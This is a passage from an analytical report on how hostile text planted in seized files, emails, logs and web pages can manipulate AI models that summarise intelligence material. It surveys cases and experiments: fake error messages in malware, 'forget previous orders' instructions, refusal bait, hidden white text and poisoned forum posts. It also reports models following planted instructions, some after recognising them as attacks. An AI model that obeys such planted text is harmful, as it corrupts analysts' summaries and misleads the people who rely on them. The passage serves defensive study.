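Finally, a lawyer might write at the top of a letter that automated systems should not process it. The lawyer is sincere and the note contains nothing false, but it is still an instruction to software. The category depends on how the text works, not on whether its author is hostile. The model shouldn't obey the note just because it appears in the letter, since the smugglers could put the same sentence above a delivery schedule. It shouldn't ignore the note either, because many countries protect letters between lawyers and clients, and the agency's rules may require people to stop reading. The model should report the note so that the agency can decide what to do under those rules.

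### The argument that this is old-fashioned deception

A sceptic could say that armies have always planted documents on each other and that a language model is merely a new reader. Operation Mincemeat is a good test of this view. In April 1943, British officers dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines major, attached a briefcase of letters to it and released it from a submarine off the coast of Spain. The letters indicated that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia and that Sicily was a decoy. Sicily was the real target. The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

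1. Deceivers influence what their enemy collects. According to the National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*, the British chose the town of Huelva partly because they expected pro-German Spanish officers there to pass on copies of important papers.
2. Intelligence staff carry the deception to someone who can act on it. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, explain that US doctrine treats the enemy's decision maker as the target and the enemy's intelligence system as a means of delivery. The German army's chief intelligence analyst, Alexis von Roenne, assessed the letters on 11 May, and by 14 May Hitler was saying that Greece and Sardinia needed reinforcements.
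3. A deception works best when the victim is ready to believe it. Ryan and Singer list ten maxims from a CIA research project of 1981, one of which is that strengthening an existing belief is easier than changing it. Hitler already feared a landing in the Balkans. Because the letters called Sicily a decoy, real signs of an attack there would also seem to confirm them.
4. Checking is the remedy, and victims fail when they neglect it. Von Roenne called the circumstances and contents "absolutely convincing proof of the reliability of the letters", in a passage from Ben Macintyre's history that appears in Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026). The Germans had not examined the body and had held the original letters for only an hour. The Independent's *Operation Mincemeat, By Ben Macintyre* adds that a German police pathologist in Spain who specialised in drowning could have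 exposed the trick, but never made the journey from Madrid.
5. An analytic model is one more reader in this chain, so the same remedy applies and nothing important has changed.

The history supports the first four steps fairly well. Britain's official historian, Michael Howard, called Mincemeat perhaps the most successful single deception of the war. It was part of a larger campaign with an invented army and dummy tanks, so it is hard to say how many German divisions moved because of the letters alone. Macintyre thinks it quite possible that von Roenne never believed the letters and passed them on because he loathed Hitler. If so, the comparison with a model is closer in one respect, because a false document can succeed through a reader who merely passes it on.

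The fifth step is the weak one. The sceptic is right about false evidence such as the letters in the briefcase, which would mislead a model, a linguist or a general for the same reasons. But the letters contained no commands. If General Archibald Nye, who wrote the main letter, had added a line ordering German intelligence to declare it genuine, von Roenne would have known at once that it was a plant. A model might follow a similar line in a seized file.

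### What a planted letter could not do

The British needed the Germans to see every word of the letters, so anyone who had doubts could reread what had persuaded von Roenne. A file, however, can contain text that reaches the model but does not appear on the analyst's screen. Spies used invisible ink to hide a message from whoever intercepted the letter. Someone who hides text in a file wants the interceptor's model to read it and the interceptor's staff to miss it. But if anyone finds a hidden paragraph addressed to an AI, it is much more suspicious than a plausible lie.

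One text can also affect every copy of a model. Another of the CIA maxims, named after the British scientist R. V. Jones, holds that deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information. Suppose the smugglers plant the same passage in the laptop, the mail thread and the public channel, and a different linguist reads each. If each linguist has a 10 per cent chance of being misled and their errors are independent, all three will be misled in one case in 1,000. If copies of one model read the three sources instead, all of them could be misled in close to one case in ten. The agency would seem to have three sources in agreement because the copies share the same weakness. Franklin and colleagues also warn that similar AI agents could fail together, though they describe this part of their framework as more theoretical.

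Finally, the author can test the text in advance. The British could not try out drafts on von Roenne. They learned only afterwards that the plan had worked, from decoded German messages and signs that someone had taken the letters out of their envelopes. The smugglers could try thousands of versions on a public model before hiding one on the laptop. Chang and colleagues describe a public contest in which people trying to manipulate an AI email assistant produced 208,095 different attack texts. The total shows how easy it is to make attempts, but is weak evidence of how many would work on an agency's system. Contestants could adapt their texts to the assistant they were attacking, whereas the smugglers would have to hope that their practice model resembled the agency's.

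### Whether source criticism already covers it

Historians and intelligence analysts practise source criticism, which means asking who wrote a document, why, and how it reached them. An experienced analyst could reply that this practice has always assumed hostile authors, and that each of these differences has an older equivalent. Laboratories examine paper and ink for details the eye misses, and agencies can examine the hidden layers of a file in the same way. An agency that distrusts one translator hires another, and it can likewise use a second model from a different developer. Deceivers have always studied the people they meant to deceive.

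Military writers have also begun to treat machines as targets of deception. Ryan and Singer expect states and armed groups to target the algorithms that support human decisions. They quote US Marine Corps doctrine that deception can aim at the human mind, the machine it relies on, or both. Deception by volume is not new. Ryan and Singer report that Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost nightly to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences.

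The reply that existing source criticism is enough is convincing for false evidence. An agency that knows how to question a letter can question a model's summary of it in the same way, provided that it keeps track of where the claim came from. The reply is less convincing for volume, because source criticism begins when somebody reads the document, and nobody will read a file that a model has ranked 30,000th.

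Source criticism is weakest against instructions. It tells an analyst how far to trust what a document says, but an instruction in one document can change what the model says about others. Suppose an analyst has marked a manual on the laptop as worthless, and the model reads it together with the buyer's emails. An instruction in the manual could make the model leave the delivery date out of its summary of the emails. The analyst would then not know when the delivery was due, despite having judged both sources correctly.

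## Cases seen so far

Malware analysts, much like people who process seized drives, examine files whose authors did not want them examined. To help work out what a suspicious program does, many analysts now extract its text and give it to a language model for a first opinion. Since early 2025, some malware authors have put text in their programs for the model to read.

### Gaslight

The publicly known case closest to intelligence work is Gaslight, malware for Apple computers. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, described it in June. Gaslight gives its operator remote control of the machine and can copy browser data and the file that holds the user's saved passwords. It first appeared on 22 May on VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files through many virus scanners.

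The program also carries 38 false system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of text that plays no part in the theft. They report exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures, or pose as security warnings. The author surrounded them with markers like those that analysis software uses to separate its own instructions from a file's contents. SentinelLABS concludes that the aim was to make a model abandon, shorten or refuse its analysis. The messages work the same way as the false line about corrupted pages in the letter on the smugglers' laptop.

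SentinelLABS has high confidence that Gaslight belongs to a group of malware aligned with North Korea, based mainly on rules in Apple's built-in malware scanner. One rule catches both Gaslight and a related program, which a second rule also catches. SentinelLABS associates both families of rules with North Korean activity. The attribution therefore depends on how Apple groups malware and on SentinelLABS's earlier work. If it is right, people working for a state have already written text to mislead a model that examines captured files.

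Nobody has shown that the messages work, and they did not stop SentinelLABS from analysing the program. SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and reports no test of the messages on any model. It names no victim, and no analyst whose model stopped analysing the program because of them. The scanners on VirusTotal still did not flag the file on 23 June, but this is not evidence that the messages work, because those scanners look for known patterns in code and do not interpret English text.

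Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the malware causes models to misinterpret or abandon their analysis and that this leads to harm, but it offers no evidence of its own for the effect. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

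This kind of trick could do more damage on a seized laptop than in malware analysis, where the analyst has one file open and will probably notice if the model stops. When software works through 50,000 files, some will fail because they are damaged or in an unusual format. If false error messages in a delivery schedule made the model stop processing it, the schedule would be listed as unreadable along with those files, and an analyst might never check it.

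### Before and after Gaslight

A cruder sample had appeared a year earlier. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program, named Skynet by its author, that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program contained one plain instruction for a model to forget its previous orders and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the program on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis.

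Skynet looked unfinished. It set up resources that it never used and printed stolen data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point Research could only speculate about why the author had included the instruction. Hendrik de Bruin, a consultant at Check Point, told The Stack that it was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication". Gaslight, which came twelve months later, is a working program with 38 messages instead of one, and its author seems to have thought about what analysis software looks like from the inside. It clearly took more effort than Skynet, but without a test it is not possible to say whether it is more effective.

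*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) identifies the first case as FRUITSHELL, which predates Skynet. This short script apparently dates from January 2025 and lets an attacker control a computer remotely. A note at the top tells AI systems that the script is harmless and only generates prime numbers, although it contains no code for doing so. The note combines this false evidence with a suggestion that analysis is unnecessary. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Talos, Cisco's security research group, found the same note word for word in nine other scripts by at least four authors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so these authors may not have known or cared whether it worked.

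Fetterman also provides the best available figure for how often these techniques work. Talos collected 84 samples from four families of malware between January 2025 and July 2026, and the most successful techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs. Skynet's attempt, by comparison, failed completely. The figure cannot be applied to Gaslight, which is not among the four families Fetterman names.

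Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect this kind of text because it has to be readable. That holds for malware, where a sentence addressed to an AI stands out among lines of code. The argument is weaker for a laptop full of letters, manuals and saved chats, where a search for such sentences would also find the owner's requests to a chatbot.

In a second case, described in September 2026 in *GuardBreaker* by the security company ESET, the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 attacked a target in Ukraine using a script with a comment that asked for help building a nuclear weapon. The group apparently hoped that a model checking the script would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious part. ESET infers from the comment that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system, but it does not report that any such system refused.

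*Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the same idea in a June campaign that spread through shared software packages. ESET mentions another package whose author repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before it reached the malicious code.

The refusal trick would need some adjustment to work on an intelligence agency. An agency that investigates weapons smugglers needs a model that can read about weapons, since a model that refuses will also fail on genuine files. The agency therefore has a practical reason to find out in advance what its model refuses to read. Otherwise, the smugglers could benefit from refusals without planting any text.

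### What people have planted on the web

Malware reports describe individual files that somebody happened to find. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide a systematic count for open-source collection in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

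The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and searched every page for them. Because news stories and tutorials also quote such phrases, they grouped the 27,860 matches by context and reviewed them, partly by hand, to see whether each one functioned as an instruction to a model. They accepted 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

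The first set of figures is the right one for estimating frequency, because Censys and Shodan returned only material that already matched. In that set, about one page in 124,000 was affected, so an agency that collected a million pages at random would pick up about eight. Real collection would be more uneven, because the affected pages cluster on a few hosts, with an average of 34 pages each. An agency would collect none if it never visited those hosts, but could collect hundreds if it copied a whole affected site.

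About 70 per cent of the 15,387 instances were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. More than half were in headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. Another 2,703 were in the body of the page but hidden by styling. The researchers could confirm only 236 as visible to a human visitor. Collection software that saves only the text of a page would discard the headers, and with them more than half of these instructions.

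The researchers also sorted the instances by apparent aim. One instance can have several aims, so the counts add up to more than the total number of instances.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Typical request to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless text |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not reuse the page or train on it |
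| Identify automated visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in a reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task for another |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | Praise a product or cite the page |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | Reveal the operator's instructions |

Most of these writers objected to companies that copy web pages in bulk. Site operators placed 78 per cent of the instances, and only 1.4 per cent were in comments and similar contributions by visitors. An agency's collection software would encounter such texts by accident, as another automated visitor. They could still be a nuisance, since a summary full of random numbers is useless even if the text was aimed at someone else.

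The attempts at promotion are closer to what an intelligence target would want. One site had put nearly the same text on 540 pages, telling models that each page was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should trust no other. If an analyst asked a model to compare ten accounts of an event and one of them carried such text, its author would be trying to influence how the model treats the other nine.

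Many of the instructions are old. The Internet Archive held copies of 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages made a year before the survey, and 66 per cent of those copies contained an injection. Agencies that stored web pages in 2024, before they had a model to read them, may already hold pages with injections. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google study of the same archive that found a 32 per cent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

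To test whether the texts worked, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted text in 3.9 per cent of trials when the page was reduced to plain text, and in 1.1 per cent when they received the page's code. The rate for small models reached 8 per cent with plain text. Commercial models whose developers keep the parameters private followed the planted text in 0.6 per cent of trials across all four forms.

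Models appeared to resist planted text more often in code than in plain text, partly because code shows that a sentence sits in a comment or has the same colour as its background. Conversion to plain text removes those clues. But part of the apparent resistance was failure to do the task. Pages in code are much longer, and about a fifth of those trials ended in an error, usually because the page did not fit into the model's context. In six trials, a model recognised the planted text as an attack and followed it anyway.

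These rates are a poor guide for an agency facing a determined opponent. Most of the people who wrote these texts aimed them at any machine that might read them and had little reason to refine the wording, while a surveillance target might work for weeks on one document. The survey also missed the places where such a target is most likely to write, because Common Crawl contains little from social media feeds or pages behind a login. It searched for known phrases, so it may have overlooked texts in other languages, disguised texts and new wordings. It would probably have missed anything the smugglers had written in Arabic on their public channel.

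### A court filing and some emails

Two further cases come from outside security research, and both involve someone with a personal interest in how the reader's model responds. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that Matthew Elliott, who was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut without a lawyer, hid instructions in tiny white letters in a July 2026 filing, directing any AI system that read the document to agree with it. A court staff member noticed odd white space, and the judge barred Elliott from filing electronically. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the instructions had no effect there. When 404 Media asked ChatGPT to decide the motion, it ruled against Elliott and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it.

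Elliott told 404 Media that the filing was an audit to find out whether the court used AI. Hidden text could in principle serve that purpose, because a litigant receives a ruling and can look for signs that a model wrote it. The smugglers would receive nothing from the agency to examine.

The discovery depended on a person looking closely at the page. JetStream's *AI Advisory* describes an earlier case in Brazil, in which a labour court's own AI review tool caught white text that two lawyers had hidden in a petition. Both courts knew who had written the document and could punish them. An agency that finds hidden text on a laptop may not know who wrote it, and warning the author would reveal that the agency has the laptop.

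Phishing emails are closer to the messages an intelligence service might intercept. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports research that the security company Barracuda published on 7 October. One email contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant, along with a password-protected attachment meant to infect the recipient's computer or steal login details. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent when summarising the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not report that a manipulated summary misled any recipient.

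An email like this could reach an intelligence agency by accident if the agency is intercepting the victim's mailbox. The agency's model would then read the same hidden instructions and may rank the scam as an urgent message. Large-scale interception collects a lot of junk mail, so agencies can expect to encounter such emails even if none of their targets is trying to manipulate a language model.

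### What officers and analysts have warned about

People with military experience have warned about prompt injection for some time. In November 2025, Defense News quoted Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, who compared a manipulated chatbot to "having a spy in your ranks". He advised organisations to limit what an assistant can access, since they cannot prevent such attacks completely. Caspi co-founded a security company that had recently found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot, so he has some technical credibility but also a commercial motive. Andre Slonopas, a member of the Virginia Army National Guard, was more worried about power plants and manufacturers than about the US Army's own tools.

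The story concerns chatbots and assistants in general, and the danger it describes is mostly theft or deletion of data. Paul Scharre's April 2026 *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* comes closer to intelligence work. It names intercepted enemy communications, along with email, as a way for malicious text to reach a model and make it follow an attacker's directions. The smugglers' mail thread would offer this route. Scharre mentions this possibility in one sentence and gives no example.

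Dekens (2026) writes in *When the Source Attacks Back* as an open-source investigator who expects such attacks. In one scenario, an investigator gives a model a hundred pages of posts, PDFs and chat exports and asks for the main people and links. The answer looks tidy, but the model has left out the one post that contradicts the rest, and a team spends days on the wrong person. Dekens describes no real investigation in which this happened. The scenario is useful mainly because it is undramatic and gives nobody in it a reason to suspect an attack.

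### The public record on intelligence agencies

As of December 2026, no case of hostile text aimed at an intelligence agency's analytic model, successful or not, is publicly known. A little-noticed court record or local news report might describe one, but nothing comparable to the reports on Gaslight has appeared.

Intelligence agencies may face such attacks more often than the public record shows. Security companies publish what they find because it attracts customers, and courts publish their decisions because they have to, but an agency has strong reasons to keep these attacks secret. Announcing that a planted file had misled its model would show the agency's other targets that the method works, and announcing a failed attempt would reveal what the agency had collected. Even the side that carried out a deception may wait years to disclose it. Ewen Montagu, one of the officers behind Operation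 Mincemeat, published his account of it in 1953, ten years after the event.

Suppose agencies around the world had discovered ten such attacks, and each had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that all ten would stay secret is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, while for a hundred attacks it is 0.95^100, or less than 1 per cent. On these invented figures, the lack of public cases is good evidence against a hundred discovered attacks but almost no evidence against ten.

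The calculation covers only attacks that somebody noticed. As far as the published accounts show, the malware analysts, the court's staff and the web researchers all found the planted text by examining the documents, not by tracing a model's wrong answer back to its cause. An agency that reads only a model's summaries would have little chance of finding such text.

Secrecy is not complete. +972 Magazine learned about Unit 8200's language model from people who had worked on it, and a serious failure could become public in the same way. But agencies adopted these models recently, and sources who can describe what a system is for may not know that one of its summaries was wrong. An agency could learn more about its own exposure by searching its stored material for text addressed to a model, as Khodayari and colleagues did with the web, though it would probably keep the result secret.

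## Manipulated summaries and research reports

An analyst who never opens the original has to detect manipulation from the summary alone. Suppose the supplier writes to the smugglers' buyer, "The ship will probably dock on Tuesday, but the customs man wants more money." Text planted elsewhere in the mail thread could corrupt the summary of this message in at least five ways, some much easier to notice than others.

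A refusal is the easiest manipulation to notice because the analyst gets no summary. As with false error messages, the risk is that the analyst blames a damaged file and moves on. In substitution, the model summarises some other text. If the original document is a message about a delivery, the analyst will notice a remark about the weather but not another plausible message about a delivery.

A summary can invent certainty by changing "will probably dock" to "will dock". An analyst may notice that the claim has no source or qualifying word, but an accurate summary of a more confident message would look the same. False emphasis is even harder to spot. The model might lead with the bribe and mention the ship in passing, or call the whole message routine, without stating anything false. Only someone who already knew the case well would find the emphasis odd.

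Counting the emails the model covered would show if it had skipped one of the 60, but nothing in the summary would show that it had dropped the words about Tuesday. The investigation that Dekens imagined went wrong through one such omission, a missing post. Models also make these mistakes with files that contain no hostile text, so finding a mistake does not prove that a file is hostile.

There is little evidence comparing these methods. Lian and colleagues planted instructions in Word documents and tested them on seven services from mid-2025. Refusal and substitution each worked on three services, and sending the reader to another website worked on four. The instruction to describe the document unfairly worked on five, including Perplexity, where none of the others worked. The sample is small, but the manipulation that worked most often was also the one that a reader of the summary would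 find hardest to detect.

An accurate summary can also make a manipulated judgement look trustworthy. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) describes an experiment in which models reviewed research papers containing instructions to be favourable or unfavourable. Most of the models accepted every paper when told to be favourable and none when told to be unfavourable, but their summaries of the papers hardly changed. A reader who checked those summaries against the papers would have found nothing wrong. An analytic model could likewise describe the supplier's email correctly and then grade it as having no intelligence value.

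### An email with a hidden second version

In August 2026, Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* described a laboratory test of substitution at the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built an Outlook add-in that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and displayed its summary. One test email was ordinary. Another looked almost identical on screen but contained 472 characters of hidden text, nearly half of the 1,009 characters that reached the model. The hidden text gave different details and an instruction to report them without mentioning the visible ones.

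Gibney decided in advance what would count as success and generated ten summaries of each email. All ten summaries of the ordinary email included the deadline of 21 August and the name of a person mentioned in the message. All ten summaries of the altered email left out both and gave a false appointment on 3 September and an amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. None of them included anything from the visible message that contradicted the false details and might have alerted the reader.

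Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. The ten runs were therefore close to repetitions of a single trial, so their ten successes are weaker evidence than ten independent successes would be. The add-in had no safeguards, and Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The test also did not separate the effect of hiding the text from the effect of the instruction.

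Gibney nevertheless told the security company ReversingLabs that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions, but one email in an unprotected test system is not enough evidence for that. In the same article, Steve Wilson, founder of a generative AI security project at the non-profit OWASP, praised the test as an educational demonstration but had seen no evidence that criminals were using the technique routinely and on a large scale.

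The smugglers could plant an instruction in the mail thread as hidden text, so that it wouldn't confuse the supplier. But if the supplier uses an AI assistant to summarise incoming mail, the assistant might report the false delivery date, and the parts would arrive on the wrong day.

### One hostile entry in a security log

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a larger experiment on summaries of security logs, the records that computers keep of events such as visits and login attempts. Attackers can write a small part of these logs, because a web server records the label that a visitor's software sends to identify itself. The experimenters put an instruction in that label in an attempt to make the model write that the security team should report the incident to the attacker's email address.

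The system under test retrieved log entries relevant to the analyst's question and gave them to one of five small open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B or Phi-3 Mini. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1 per cent. That average covers nine very different conditions of 250 runs each. The rates below are shares of all runs in a condition, including runs in which the hostile entry never reached the model.

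| Size of the log collection | One hostile entry | One hostile entry disguised as a relevant event | Several hostile entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 logs | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 logs | 0% | 0% (never retrieved) | 14.0% |
| 100 logs | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% | 1.2% |

In two of the four conditions where the attack never succeeded, the search step never retrieved the hostile entry, so those runs did not test whether the models would follow it. In the other two, the models received the entry every time and never followed it. Excluding the 500 runs without retrieval raises the overall attack success rate to 20.7 per cent.

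About nine in ten of the successes came from collections of only 10 logs, where there were few other entries alongside the hostile one. Intelligence work can produce similarly small collections because analysts deliberately narrow their searches. An analyst who asks for a summary of the buyer's emails from one week may give the model ten messages, and planted text in any of them would make up a large part of what it reads.

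A large collection is not dependable protection, though. The search step never picked the disguised entry from 50 logs but always picked it from 100, and *The blind sentinel* does not explain why. Results this uneven probably depend on the particular logs in the test, so an agency can't use them to work out how many documents would be enough.

In one manipulated summary, Mistral 7B stated as fact that, under the security team's protocol, staff should report the problem to a particular address. The address belonged to the attacker, and the operator's instructions contained no such protocol. A busy reader would have had little reason to question a sentence that sounded like the organisation's own rules.

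Averaged over the nine conditions, the attack succeeded in 26.4 per cent of runs with Qwen 2.5 7B but only 2.4 per cent with Phi-3 Mini. Emerging Evaluations Project warns against choosing a model based on these rates, because a model that ignores an attacker's instructions may be bad at following instructions in general.

### How newer models do

These models are small and, by late 2026, old. The five in the log experiment date from 2024 or earlier. They are still relevant to organisations that want to keep sensitive data on their own machines, but an intelligence agency could afford to run much larger ones.

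Newer commercial models resist planted instructions much better. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which correspond to failure rates of 0.01 and 2.87 per cent. If OpenAI used comparable tests, indirect attacks succeeded about a quarter less often against the newer model. Indirect attacks still succeeded far more often than direct ones. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

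Determined attackers still succeed. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to take over agents without the user noticing, and succeeded against all 13 models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark published in November 2026 by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Its tasks include analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. These are closer to an analyst's work than booking a flight is, but the attackers aim to steal data or tamper with systems. Neither result shows how often hostile text would make a current model put a wrong date in a summary.

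### Research agents and public posts

A model could ignore every planted instruction and still repeat a planted false claim. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, Cornell Tech, 2026) investigates this problem in agents that break a question into several web searches, read the results and write a report with cited sources. The researchers planted short recommendations for things that do not exist, including a restaurant, a dating app and a roadside-assistance company. The recommendations sounded like an enthusiastic customer's and contained no instructions to the model, so they were false evidence rather than indirect prompt injection.

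The study used 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as how to cancel an internet contract, where to eat Mexican food near Austin and which cryptocurrency to buy. These were only 16 basic questions, each worded in about 11 ways. Three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered them using Google search results, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports.

In runs without planted text, between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where members of the public write the content, such as Reddit and YouTube. Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence as the share of questions in a group for which an agent retrieves that page. OmniThink retrieved one video comparing vacuum cleaners for all 11 wordings of a question, which gave the video a recurrence of 1. Every system retrieved at least one publicly written page for two or more questions in at least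 10 of the 11 topic groups. Someone who adds a sentence to such a page can therefore reach many readers without knowing exactly what any of them will ask.

Software intercepted the search results and, whenever the chosen page came up by itself, added about 13 words to the short extract shown under its link. The researchers posted nothing on the web. They recorded whether the system retrieved the altered page, whether the report cited it and whether the report mentioned the invented name.

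The formula for the result is short. If E is the event that the altered page is among those retrieved and M is the event that the report contains the invented name, then

Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M | E)

The last term is the probability that a report mentions the name, given that the system retrieved the page. In general, another term would cover reports that mention the name without retrieval, but it is zero here because the researchers made up the names and saw no mentions without retrieval. Co-STORM retrieved the page in 60.6 per cent of runs and mentioned the name in 50.6 per cent of those, so the name appeared in about 30.7 per cent of all its reports (0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307).

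The table gives these results first, then those for whole discussion threads. The columns marked "all runs" include every run, while those marked "if retrieved" include only runs in which an altered page reached the system.

| System and test | Retrieved, all runs | Cited, all runs | Mentioned, all runs | Cited, if retrieved | Mentioned, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, one page, 13 words | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
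| STORM, one page, 13 words | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 72.5% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink, one page, 13 words | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| Co-STORM, three whole threads | 35.7% | 35.7% | 18.8% | 100% | 52.5% |
| STORM, three whole threads | 75.6% | 41.7% | 30.7% | 55.2% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink, three whole threads | 61.7% | 46.7% | 18.3% | 75.7% | 29.7% |

The paper's abstract is misleading on this point. It states that reports cited the planted content in 38 to 51 per cent of cases, but the detailed results show that these rates count only cases where the planted content was retrieved. The name appeared in 22 to 37 per cent of all reports.

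In the whole-thread test, the systems read complete Reddit discussions, typically about 1,000 words long, instead of short extracts. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads, so planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of everything retrieved. The invented name still appeared in 30 to 53 per cent of reports for which the system had retrieved an altered thread, and in 18 to 31 per cent of all reports. These figures come from three threads, although the abstract describes the test as poisoning an entire subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums.

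A separate test covered whole forums, using the short extracts. The name appeared in 41 per cent of all Co-STORM's reports, 51 per cent of STORM's and 20 per cent of OmniThink's. OmniThink retrieved altered pages in 86 per cent of runs, much more often than in the one-page test, but mentioned the name slightly less often overall, so retrieving more planted text does not always produce more mentions.

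A follow-up on medical supplements shows why it helps to measure retrieval and mention separately. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on supplements said that people were already attempting such manipulation there. Zhang and colleagues then gave Co-STORM 460 questions from real forum posts, with planted text recommending a compound that does not exist. The system retrieved that text for 21.5 per cent of the questions and mentioned the compound for 10 per cent. When it retrieved the text, it mentioned the compound 46.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50.6 per cent in the main experiment. The overall mention rate was lower than the main experiment's 31 per cent nearly entirely because the system retrieved the planted text less often, as the questions were more varied and led to more varied pages.

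None of this shows how current commercial products would respond, because Zhang and colleagues could not intercept the products' searches and considered it unethical to publish false recommendations on the live web. They did examine which sources two products cited for the 176 questions. Publicly written pages accounted for 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. A product that relies less on such pages gives attackers fewer opportunities to manipulate it, although OpenAI's system may have read pages that it did not cite.

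### Whether the reports looked plausible

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a manipulated report is at least as plausible as a clean one. They used software to score how similar in meaning each manipulated report was to the clean report on the same question, and did not ask any people to read the reports. The average scores were between 0.86 and 0.89, where 1 means identical. Pairs of clean reports from the same topic group scored lower, between 0.72 and 0.80.

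The comparison favours the manipulated reports because each answered the same question as its clean counterpart, while the pairs of clean reports answered different questions or different wordings, which would make them less alike in any case. Two clean reports on an identical question would have been a better standard. The scores do show that the planted recommendation left most of the report unchanged, so a reader would find no sudden change of style or subject. They don't measure whether the reader would doubt the recommendation itself.

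The paper's examples are more worrying than its scores. In one, OmniThink wrote that local people consistently praised the invented restaurant, and attached two citations to a sentence about its food, both to the websites of real restaurants. A reader who checked them would find no mention of the invented one, and might not think to look at the Reddit thread further down the list, where the claim came from.

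### The smugglers' channel

The smugglers already own a page that many questions lead to, so they do not need to search for one. If the analyst asks what the group is planning, a system that searches public sources will almost certainly retrieve the group's channel, and the chance of a mention will be close to the conditional rate. Suppose the smugglers announce a false delivery, and the model repeats it in 40 per cent of the reports for which it retrieves the post. If a question about the group has a 95 per cent chance of retrieving the post, the delivery appears in 38 per cent of reports on the group. If a general question about weapons smuggling in the region has a 20 per cent chance, the delivery appears in 8 per cent of those reports.

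Strangers who comment on the channel are much like the attacker in the study, who adds a sentence to somebody else's page. A rival group could announce a delivery in the comments, and a careless summary might attribute it to the smugglers.

The 40 per cent figure is invented, and a better one can't be derived from the study. The study counted every mention of an invented restaurant as a success for the attacker, because a diner can't use a restaurant that doesn't exist. For an analyst, a false delivery date does harm mainly when the report states it as fact instead of attributing it to the channel. The study did not count attributed and unattributed claims separately, so its mention rates are weak evidence of how often a report would state a false claim as fact.

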